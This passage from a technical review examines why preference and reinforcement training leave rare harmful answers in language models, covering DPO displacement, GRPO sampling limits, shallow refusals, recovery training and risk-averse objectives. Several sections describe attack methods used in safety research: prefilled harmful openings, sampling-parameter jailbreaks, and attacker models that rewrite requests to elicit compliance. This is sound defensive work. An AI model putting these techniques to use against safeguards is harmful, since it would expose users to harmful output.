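The penalty is zero when a response keeps its reference probability and grows as the probability moves away in either direction. It prevented the large fall in the probability of preferred responses, and the resulting models handled harmful requests nearly as well as DPO models, with fewer unnecessary refusals. However, the penalty also applies to the rejected response, so it discourages making a harmful answer much rarer than it was in the reference model. It does not apply to responses outside the pair.

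*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) focuses on those outside responses and attributes displacement to the missing normalisation of DPO's implied reward. When $Z(x)$ cancels out of the DPO loss, nothing in the loss accounts for how much probability unseen responses have. This explanation agrees with the coverage argument. The paper proposes a regulariser to restore some control over the probability of unseen responses, but any practical method can only approximate $Z(x)$.

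Another approach replaces the reverse KL in the RLHF objective with a different measure of drift. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) considers measures that average a function $f(t)$ of the ratio $t$ between the trained and reference probabilities. It proves that a measure can prevent the chosen and rejected responses from both losing probability only if $f$ is smallest at a ratio of 1 or more. The reverse KL in its usual form, $t \log t$, is smallest at about 0.37, so it fails this condition. Meeting the condition does not guarantee success. The main experiments used one model and one dataset.

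Researchers also disagree about whether to discard similar pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes displacement as a critical issue but keeps such pairs, using them as a source of local information rather than as direct targets for the loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also keeps them, and reports better results on UltraFeedback than two methods that add a term to the DPO loss. In general chat, a pair of similar answers may well contain useful information about style, but two refusals of the same harmful request contain little that would improve safety, so the case for discarding them is stronger.

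### Displacement during online training

Displacement can occur even with fresh samples. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found it in GRPO on mathematics problems. They had small models write eight answers per question. For each question with both right and wrong answers, they applied a single GRPO update, always from the same starting weights. For some questions, the update made the right answers less likely or only barely more likely. They count these very small gains as displacement, so their definition is looser than that of Razin and colleagues.

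Similarity was again the cause, because the wrong answers that did the most damage were nearly right, and GRPO penalised their correct steps along with the mistake. Removing all penalties on wrong answers usually made the right ones gain more probability, but it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8 percent. Reducing the penalty only on tokens that resembled the right answers raised the score from 41.1 to 41.9 percent.

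The effect can build up over a longer run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, used GRPO to train models to answer questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability of right answers fell slowly while the reward was still rising. That probability then fell sharply, the updates became very large, and training collapsed. The lost probability went to random tokens, which the models began to produce. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work in which PPO was comparatively stable on such tasks, so the result may not apply to every online method.

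Neither experiment involved refusals. Whether the same thing could happen in safety training depends partly on the reward. A group of refusals with equal scores produces no update. But if the reward model also grades tone or helpfulness, the scores differ slightly, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns small differences into full-sized advantages. GRPO would then push down some refusals in favour of very similar ones, much as DPO did in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

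Unlike training on a frozen dataset, online training can correct a large displacement, because the harmful completions would appear in the next samples and an accurate reward model would penalise them. It should therefore be better at preventing a collapse like Llama's than at preventing a hundredfold increase in the probability of a very rare harmful answer, which would still seldom be sampled.

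Iterative DPO is similar, but it samples new answers less often. Razin and colleagues note that it also further trains a model that already refuses most requests, but they tested only one round. If the model gives a harmful answer to a prompt with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses, the chance that a new pair contains one of each is $2p(1-p)$. This is 37.5 percent of pairs when $p$ is one in four, but only about one pair in 500 when $p$ is one in 1,000, where nearly all the other pairs compare two refusals.

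## Why on-policy training learns little from answers it rarely samples

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 times, and GRPO samples a group of 16 responses each time it visits that prompt. Only about one group in 625 will contain a harmful answer. The other 624 contain only refusals, which give GRPO no signal if the reward depends only on whether an answer is harmful. After ten visits, there is a 98.4 percent chance that none of the responses is harmful. The trainer would need about 430 visits for an even chance of sampling a harmful answer.

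### Groups without contrast

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the general formula. If a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent samples contains both harmful and safe answers with probability

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Probability of a harmful answer | Mixed groups, $G = 16$ | Mixed groups, $G = 64$ |
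|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0016% | 0.0064% |

The formula is symmetric, so the signal also disappears when nearly every sample is harmful. Chen and colleagues worry more about that case. In their runs on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. They call prompts that the model already answers safely "saturated", but these are the prompts that rare harmful answers come from. The label makes sense if the aim is a low average rate, because a prompt with a $p$ of one in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the average.

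Other tasks have the same problem. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 74 percent of GRPO groups gave no signal when a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a coding benchmark, mostly because every answer in the group was wrong. A safety-trained model would get no signal from more than 98 percent of its groups of 16 on any prompt with a $p$ below one in 1,000.

A graded reward avoids exact ties. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that a safety judge's probability worked better as a GRPO reward than the same judge's yes-or-no verdict. On a Llama model, the graded reward cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks to 15.3 percent or less. All 15 saved versions of that model lost to the original in a test of general helpfulness until the reward included a helpfulness term. In a group of 16 refusals, though, a graded score can only rank one refusal against another. That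 ranking makes harmful answers rarer if the low-scoring refusals share a feature with them, such as a half-compliant opening. Otherwise the update trains on differences in wording, which risks the displacement that similar responses can cause.

Chen and colleagues instead add a supervised term that raises the probability of a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt. They averaged error rates over three sets of harmful requests and one set of harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. For Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO raised this average from 22.6 to 24.9 percent, while their full method lowered it to 1.7 percent. On three other models, plain GRPO lowered the average, but by less than the full method did. The full method also filters the samples and changes the reward and the KL penalty, so the supervised term may account for only part of the improvement.

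### Small differences in reward give small gradients

PPO does not compare responses within a group, but it has a related weakness. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the model's responses to it all score about the same. The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the model's weights. If $V(x;\theta)$ is the average reward on prompt $x$ for a model with weights $\theta$, then

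$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\big(\mathrm{STD}[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits react to a change in the weights. The last factor contains the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses, which depends only on their scores, not on their wording.

If refusals score 1 and harmful answers score 0, the standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about $\sqrt{p}$ when $p$ is small. The theorem's upper limit on the gradient therefore shrinks in proportion to $p^{1/3}$, so a hundredfold fall in $p$ lowers the limit by a factor of only 4.6. The true gradient can shrink much faster.

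For PPO, the limit has an extra term proportional to the distance between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. This distance is zero at the start of each round and usually stays small, so PPO's gradient vanishes under the same conditions. Optimizers such as Adam do not solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient summed over the whole batch, and a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little to that sum.

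In three of the seven text-generation datasets that Razin and colleagues examined, many prompts had rewards that were low and hardly varied. Reinforcement learning improved the answers to these prompts much less than supervised training did. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding a bonus for varied output were not enough to fix this. A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1 percent of the prompts reached 96 percent of the reward that it reached after supervised training on all of them.

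That remedy does not directly apply to rare harmful answers. It makes the rewards vary by teaching the model good answers that it hardly ever gave. On a prompt that the model nearly always refuses, the rewards would vary more only if the model complied more often. The trainer can avoid increasing compliance by taking harmful answers from elsewhere and using them as negative examples, as in offline preference pairs.

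### A toy model with two answers

A toy model gives a rough idea of how quickly training slows down as harmful answers become rarer. It has one prompt and two possible answers, a refusal that scores 1 and a harmful answer that scores 0. Training has no KL term and adjusts only $z$, the logit of the harmful answer minus that of the refusal. Let $t$ be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

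Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -p(1-p)$$

The push is proportional to $p$ because the harmful answer affects training only as often as the model gives it. A change in $z$ then changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, so for small $p$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx -p^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p(0)} + t$$

Lowering $p$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes $10{,}000 - 100 = 9{,}900$ units of $t$. The next factor of 100 takes 990,000.

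Now suppose DPO trains on a pair that contains both answers. If $g$ is how far $z$ has fallen since training began, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta g}}$$

At the start, $g$ is zero and the push is $\beta/2$, whether the model gives the harmful answer once in ten times or once in a billion. The push weakens slowly as $g$ grows.

| Fall in $p$ | Expected reward | GRPO, $G=16$ | DPO on the pair, $\beta = 0.1$ |
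|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.0001 | 9,900 | 2,600 | 105 |
| 0.0001 to 0.000001 | 990,000 | 256,000 | 139 |

The useful comparison is down each column rather than across columns, because trainers choose different learning rates for different methods. The second hundredfold reduction takes 100 times as long as the first under the two online methods, but only about a third longer under DPO.

The GRPO column follows from how GRPO normalises scores. A lone harmful answer in a group of $G$ responses gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about −3.9 for 16 responses. This multiplies the average push by $\sqrt{G-1}$, but the push is still proportional to $p$. Learning slows less as $p$ falls if groups are so large that most contain several harmful answers. Each harmful answer's advantage is then about $-1/\sqrt{p}$, and the average push is proportional to $\sqrt{p}$. For a $p$ of one in 10,000,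 that would take groups of tens of thousands of responses.

The slowdown comes from sampling, not from the choice of loss. Iterative DPO uses the DPO loss, but its average gradient is also proportional to $p$, because freshly sampled pairs rarely include a harmful answer. Supervised training on the refusal alone is no better, because it maximises $\log(1-p)$, whose gradient with respect to $z$ is $-p$. To get a gradient that does not shrink with $p$, the trainer has to add the harmful answer itself to the data.

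On-policy training also needs many samples to make a rare harmful answer much rarer. Suppose that each sampled harmful answer makes harmful answers a fifth less likely, which is roughly where PPO's clipping stops an update. Reducing their rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million then takes 21 harmful samples. The first arrives after about 10,000 responses on average, and each later one takes 25 percent more responses than the one before. In total, the trainer would need about 4.3 million responses to this one prompt.

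Objectives that give extra weight to the worst answers, such as those based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), can increase each harmful sample's effect on training, but they don't make harmful samples more common.

### How far the toy model can be trusted

The toy model makes DPO look better than it is. It has only two answers, so any probability that the harmful one loses must go to the refusal and cannot move to other harmful answers. It also leaves out the many harmful answers that appear in no pair, which DPO steadily makes less likely only if its effect spreads beyond the pairs. On-policy sampling at least draws harmful answers in proportion to how often the model gives them, so the few it draws tend to be the kinds that matter most.

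The main reply to the sampling argument is that online training also benefits when learning spreads from one prompt to another. The toy model can be extended to two prompts, one that gets a harmful answer 10 percent of the time and one that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 times. If training can only shift both logits by the same amount, as if the model had a single tendency to refuse, then after about 2,000 units of $t$ the first prompt's $p$ has fallen to one in 1,000 and the second's to just under one in a million. Trained on its own, the second prompt would have needed 990,000 units. With the shared shift, it improves even if the trainer never samples its harmful answer.

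With perfect sharing, the most common failure in the training set therefore determines how quickly all the others decline. Progress slows once that failure is also rare, with the next hundredfold reduction taking about 200,000 units. Real networks fall somewhere between perfect sharing and none. Angell and colleagues found that paraphrasing a request could turn a very rare harmful answer into a common one, which suggests that safety training can affect two versions of the same request very differently.

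GRPO training in *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) worked better than the group arithmetic would suggest. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 800 harmful requests that it already refused and about 800 rewritten requests that it answered. Most groups therefore contained only refusals or only compliant answers, and the researchers describe the resulting signal as close to zero. Training still raised the refusal rate on the rewritten requests from 0 to 48 percent. A few mixed groups may have been enough, or the effect may have spread from some prompts to others. But this failure was very common, so the result does not show that a one-in-10,000 failure would respond in the same way.

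### Text after an opening that the model never samples

On-policy training also has a blind spot within each response. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by that of the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make harmful answers rare by lowering only the probability that the model opens with compliance. Once the model nearly always starts with a refusal, it almost never samples text that follows a compliant opening, so the reward has almost no influence on that text. If the model does pick a compliant first token, it may continue much as it would have without safety training.

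In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) present evidence that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent. They also compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on a set of harmful answers, and found that the predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that.

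Starting a model's answers with a few words of refusal can prevent most harmful answers, even without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, answered 68.6 percent of the instructions harmfully. When the researchers made its answers start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Models evidently learn before safety training that a refusal tends to continue as a refusal, so a model can do well on ordinary safety tests even if safety training changes only how its answers begin.

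Offline training has the same problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that gradients concentrate on early tokens whatever the training objective, because later tokens follow predictably from earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO, too, mainly changed the first few tokens. When the rejected answer in a DPO pair is harmful, the loss does make the text after its compliant opening less likely. But the preferred answer refuses from the beginning, so the data contain no example of a model refusing after it has begun to comply.

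### Training the model to turn back

Qi and colleagues wrote such examples, each consisting of a harmful instruction, the first part of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. The text is incoherent, and they point out that neither human writers nor a model would be likely to produce it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples along with ordinary harmless instructions. In half of the draws, the refusal came straight after the instruction, and in the rest it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer.

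They then started the model's answers with the opening tokens of harmful ones and counted how often it continued harmfully:

| Harmful tokens supplied | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

If the same reduction applied to compliant openings that the model samples by chance, and those openings stayed equally common, the tail probability would fall about fifteenfold at five tokens. The actual factor could be quite different, because another model wrote the openings in this test. A second experiment comes closer to testing the tail, using an attack that varies the temperature and the top-k and top-p settings to get harmful answers by sampling. The attack's success rate fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent on the 330 instructions, and from 84.3 to 1.0 percent on another set. The model's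 win rate in a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

Zhao and colleagues compared several offline methods on the same kind of test. Their own method combines recovery examples with a penalty on harmful answers. A variant gives more weight to the tokens that turn an answer back into a refusal.

| Training | Harmful continuations, Llama-3-8B | Harmful continuations, Gemma-2-2B |
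|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 34.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| Supervised recovery examples | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Recovery examples and penalty | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| The same, weighted | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain over DPO came with the supervised recovery examples. The improvement was much smaller against harmful conversations that build up over several turns, where the weighted version lowered the attack success rate for Llama-3-8B from 52.1 to 44.7 percent.

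Online training can also reach rarely sampled answers if the trainer chooses where sampling starts. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) gives the current model a forced harmful opening, samples a group of continuations and applies GRPO to them. The penalty grows with each further harmful token until the model returns to refusing, so an earlier return scores better. The continuations are on-policy even though the opening is not. This largely removes the sampling limit for text that follows the supplied openings, but openings the trainer did not foresee remain as hard to reach as before.

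### Exploration bonuses

The standard way to handle rarely tried actions in reinforcement learning is to reward the learner for exploring. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how online RLHF and DPO do this through optimism. Roughly, when the data leave a response's reward uncertain, an optimistic method assumes the reward could be high, which encourages the model to try the response and collect a label.

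Optimistic exploration favors responses that might be better than the current ones, so it is poorly suited to finding rare failures, which are worse. Suppose a reward model scores refusals at 1, give or take 0.1, and a familiar kind of harmful answer at −1, give or take 0.5. The harmful answer then scores at most −0.5, so the exploration bonus doesn't encourage sampling it, and its rate can stay at one in 10,000 indefinitely.

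A reward model might score a harmful answer unlike anything in its data at 0.2, give or take 1. An optimistic method would use the upper score of 1.2 and so favor that answer. If a reliable judge then labels it, the label corrects a dangerous error in the reward model. Optimism can therefore find harmful answers that the reward model might overrate. But it makes such answers more common until they are labeled, and without fresh labels they may stay common.

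Offline methods often use the opposite principle, pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data do not cover. The 2025 paper derives a version of DPO in which pessimism becomes a term that raises the probability of responses from a chosen baseline distribution. If the baseline consists of good refusals, this term resembles the supervised term that kept the probability of refusals from falling in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Reversing the term's sign to get optimism would lower the probability of those refusals.

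A simpler kind of exploration bonus rewards entropy, which is a measure of how varied the model's output is. Chen, Zhang and colleagues analyse what happens when every response in a group gets the same reward, so that only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus remain. With weights $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$, the best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_H}$$

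Raising the temperature to $1/\alpha$ would have the same effect on whole responses. They derived the formula for prompts where every response the model is likely to produce is unsafe, and found that unsafe answers to difficult prompts became more varied during training. The formula is also worrying for prompts that the model nearly always refuses. With two possible answers and an $\alpha$ of 0.9, a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million would rise to about four in a million. With an $\alpha$ of 0.5, it would rise to one in 1,000. The reward would counteract this once harmful answers appeared in the samples, but until then nothing in the bonus favours a refusal.

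### Hotter training samples

A trainer can also raise the sampling temperature during training. In the two-answer model, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 increases the probability of a harmful answer from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, so about one in seven groups of 16 answers contains it. But the samples then come from a different distribution than the one the trainer wants to improve.

Several methods can handle this mismatch, but each has a drawback. Importance weights correct for it by counting each harmful sample as a hundredth of a sample, so the average push is exactly as weak as before, only less noisy. PPO's ratio $\rho$ has a worse problem if it compares the model's probability at $T=1$ with the probability at which the answer was drawn. For the harmful answer, this ratio starts at about 0.01, far below the lower clipping limit. When the advantage is negative, the sample therefore contributes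 nothing to the gradient.

The trainer can avoid both problems by using $T=2$ throughout and treating the hotter policy as the one being trained. In the toy model, this makes the push about 50 times stronger, and the lower logit also makes the harmful answer rarer at $T=1$. For a real model, $T=2$ also produces more incoherent text, and some of the training would go toward failures that users rarely see at normal settings.

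### Training against an adversarial prompter

Changing the prompts can keep failures common without changing how the model samples its answers. An adversarial prompter is a second model, or the same model in a second role, that rewrites requests to make the model being trained fail. If it succeeds, groups contain harmful answers again, and training can use the reward to make them less likely. In the extended toy model, this would mean adding new prompts with a high $p$ whenever the old ones became too safe. Answers to plain requests would also become safer, to the extent that they depend on the same tendency to refuse.

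Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model in both roles. Each round has these steps:

1. The model, as attacker, receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, trying to keep its intent.
2. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten request.
3. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether it was a refusal.
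4. The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite for these outcomes, plus a reward for keeping the original intent.
5. Both roles train on their rewards.

The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything.

They compared this self-play with online training of the defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions sampled fresh answers from the current model, so the comparison tests the effect of fresh prompts. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, these were the shares of requests that drew harmful answers:

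| Training | Adversarial requests, WildGuardTest | Adversarial requests, WildJailbreak | Plain requests, WildGuardTest | Plain requests, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Fixed prompts | 9.4% | 51.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Self-play roughly halved the harmful answers to adversarial requests compared with training on fixed prompts, but it also used about 50 percent more training samples, which may explain part of the gain. With fixed prompts, the defender soon reached near-perfect safety on its own training set, and Liu and colleagues attribute its weaker results elsewhere to overfitting. We would expect much the same from the sampling argument, because the defender has little left to learn once the fixed prompts stop producing failures.

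On plain requests, the two methods tied on HarmBench and were close to zero on WildGuardTest. Rates this low, from benchmarks not built for repeated sampling, cannot show which model gives fewer rare harmful answers. Both models also became much worse at general conversation. Adding supervised training on ordinary answers restored this ability but reversed some of the safety gain, and the rate on WildJailbreak rose to 37.2 percent for self-play.

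The prompter needs to keep changing as well. When the researchers trained only the prompter against a fixed defender, 86.3 percent of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30 percent. A prompter that settles on one tactic would give the defender plenty of mixed groups but little variety to generalise from.

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither role can do better by changing its strategy, the defender's response to any prompt has a reward of at least zero, the score of a plain refusal. They present this as a safety guarantee. But like the regret bounds for RLHF, it applies to an average over responses, so it allows rare harmful answers even at equilibrium. They also acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

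Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that one model should not serve as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They instead train two separate models at the same time, using a DPO-style loss on a judge's comparisons of pairs of responses. They also reject giving the two models exactly opposite rewards, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker earns reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

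In one version of their method, Paulus and colleagues draw training samples from a moving average of recent versions of each model. They report that these slightly outdated samples made training considerably more stable than purely on-policy ones. An averaged model may also keep giving some harmful answers that the current model has nearly stopped giving, which could help with rare failures. They report better results on HarmBench and against adaptive attacks than earlier methods. Their pairwise judge must choose a winner even between two refusals, so the loss always provides a training signal, but this can also make good refusals less likely.

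Markasserithodi and colleagues first trained an attacker, then used its successful rewrites to train the defender. After GRPO had brought the defender's refusal rate on these rewrites to 48 percent, they sampled many answers at a temperature of 1.5 and fine-tuned the defender on the best refusals. When sampling produced no refusal, they used one written by another model, so the supervised data included refusals that on-policy sampling had not found.

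The resulting defender generalised beyond the attacks it had trained on. Its average StrongREJECT score, which measures how useful the harmful answers are, fell by 43.2 percent across five other attack methods. A defender trained the same way on a fixed family of attacks did not generalise like this. The gains were uneven, and requests translated into less common languages became slightly more successful on one of the two test sets. The model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts, but its score on the MT-Bench conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

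The attacker's success rate against the defender was 0 percent on the plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench. If the defender answered each of the benchmark's 100 requests once, the average success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent by the rule of three.

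## Training objectives that give weight to the worst answers

Training with an adversarial prompter changes the prompts but not the objective. A model that perfectly maximised the usual RLHF objective would still give some harmful answers, so several groups have tried objectives that put more weight on the worst answers.

### The tail that remains at the optimum

The ideal policy weights each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If every refusal scores $\Delta$ points more than every harmful answer, the odds of a harmful answer are therefore

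$$\frac{P^*(\text{harmful})}{P^*(\text{refusal})} = \frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{harmful})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{refusal})}\; e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference odds are 0.01 and the gap $\Delta$ is 5. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives about 67 harmful answers per million. With $\beta = 0.5$, it gives about 0.5 per million. More training cannot lower these rates, because the policy is already optimal for the objective. Only a safer reference policy, a wider gap or a smaller $\beta$ would lower them. Online RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, so perfect optimisation with either method would give the same rate of harmful answers.

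Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the refusal to the harmful answer 99.3 percent of the time if the gap is 5, and in all but about one comparison in 22,000 if it is 10. At $\beta = 1$, the resulting tails differ by a factor of about 150, yet a hundred comparisons that all favour the refusal are consistent with either gap. Preference data therefore give little information about how large the ideal tail is.

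The gap also varies among harmful answers. If the reward model overrates a few of them, their smaller gaps can let them make up nearly the whole tail. Suppose that 1 percent of the reference policy's harmful answers have a gap of 1 and the rest have a gap of 5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal policy gives the first kind about 14 times per million answers and all the others together about 0.5 times.

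At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a gap of 5 for every harmful answer would leave about two harmful answers in a trillion trillion. Angell and colleagues measured far larger tails in released models. If those models were trained on an objective of this kind, either some harmful answers had small gaps or training stopped well short of the optimum.

### How safe answers can offset harmful ones

Some developers train a separate cost model that gives unsafe answers a positive cost $C(x,y)$ and safe ones a negative cost. They then maximise the usual RLHF objective with the constraint that the average cost is at most zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that very safe answers can offset unsafe ones, an effect they call safety compensation. In their example, a model answers one prompt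 with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though its second answer is unsafe.

The same can happen when a model answers a single prompt repeatedly. If each refusal has a harm score of −10 and each harmful answer has a score of +5, the average stays at or below zero unless more than two thirds of the answers are harmful.

The usual training method subtracts $\lambda C(x,y)$ from the reward, which widens the reward gap between refusals and harmful answers. It raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the average cost is above zero and lowers it while the average is below. Once safe answers have brought the average below zero, $\lambda$ shrinks and so does the extra gap. Peng and colleagues show that training under the average constraint did not make a model safer when its average cost was already below zero, even though nearly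 half of its responses were unsafe.

Their remedy is to count only positive costs, replacing $C$ with

$$\{C(x,y)\}^+ = \max(C(x,y),\, 0)$$

A refusal now counts as zero however safe it is, and the average in the two-prompt example becomes +2.5. In each training round, the current model answers a batch of prompts, and the algorithm separates safe responses from unsafe ones. It trains on the safe responses for reward alone, and for the unsafe ones it also penalises cost with a weight of $\lambda$. This lowered the number of unsafe responses from the same starting model.

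Peng and colleagues prove that the rectified problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe, which no model that uses softmax can fully achieve. Rare failures also barely change the rectified average. A harmful answer with a cost of 5 and a probability of one in 10,000 raises it by only 0.0005, and most batches would average exactly zero.

High-confidence constraints address a different problem, the error in estimating an average cost from a limited sample. They require an upper confidence limit on the average, rather than the estimate itself, to stay below the threshold. Safety compensation can still occur if negative costs count toward the average. A developer could prevent it by constraining the share of harmful answers instead, but showing with 95 percent confidence that this share is below one in 10,000 requires a sample of about 30,000 answers with no harmful ones.

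### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the average over all outcomes with the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\right]$$

Here $q_\alpha(R)$ is the reward below which a fraction $\alpha$ of the outcomes fall. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and with $\alpha = 0.2$ it is the average of the worst fifth. If refusals score 1, harmful answers score 0 and the tail probability $p$ is less than $\alpha$, it equals

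$$1 - \frac{p}{\alpha}$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, the ordinary average is 0.9999 and the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 0.9995. The harmful answers count five times as much in the CVaR, but they still lower it by only 0.0005.

In this two-score example, maximising CVaR minus the usual KL penalty gives the same optimum as ordinary RLHF with $\beta$ multiplied by $\alpha$. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 5 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the ideal tail falls from 67 to 0.5 per million, just as it did when $\beta$ fell to 0.5.

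### Risk-averse RLHF

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, built CVaR into PPO. Their method has these steps:

1. Fine-tune the starting model on examples of the kind of text it should write, such as positive film reviews.
2. In each round, draw 128 prompts and have the model write one continuation for each.
3. Score the continuations with a fixed reward model.
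4. Keep those with the lowest scores, discard the rest, and update the model with PPO on the ones kept.

The model needs to train on some successes early on, so the algorithm keeps the whole batch for the first 30 rounds. It then steadily reduces the share it keeps, reaching 40 percent for film reviews and 20 percent for online comments after 95 percent of the training rounds.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on three writing tasks. The model had to continue film reviews from the IMDB website in a positive tone, and to continue Wikipedia discussion comments (the Jigsaw dataset) and web text (RealToxicityPrompts) without toxicity. Many prompts were already negative or toxic. The table gives the average scores of GPT-2, a small early language model, on the worst of those prompts, where higher is better:

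| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |

Average reward improved along with reward on the worst prompts. In single runs, the average over all test prompts rose from 4.29 to 4.58 for GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts and from 1.01 to 1.24 for the larger GPT-J on film reviews. This is probably because the difficult prompts had the most room for improvement.

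The training also reduced fluency. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed sample of normal text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 on film reviews. Focusing harder on the worst continuations increased both the benefit and the loss of fluency. In another comparison on film reviews, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

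The tail in these experiments consists mainly of difficult prompts, because each batch contains one continuation per prompt and the algorithm compares continuations across prompts. The test results also cover the worst prompts, not the worst of many answers to the same prompt. They show that the method improves answers to difficult prompts on which the model often fails, but they don't measure how often it fails on a prompt it usually handles well.

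### One model for several levels of risk

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define the tail separately for each prompt, which is closer to the tail probability of a refusal. Their model takes $\alpha$ as an extra input, so a user can choose how cautious it should be without retraining it. During training, the current model writes several answers to each prompt at a randomly chosen $\alpha$, and the algorithm uses an equivalent form of CVaR:

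$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta - G,\, 0)\right]\right\}$$

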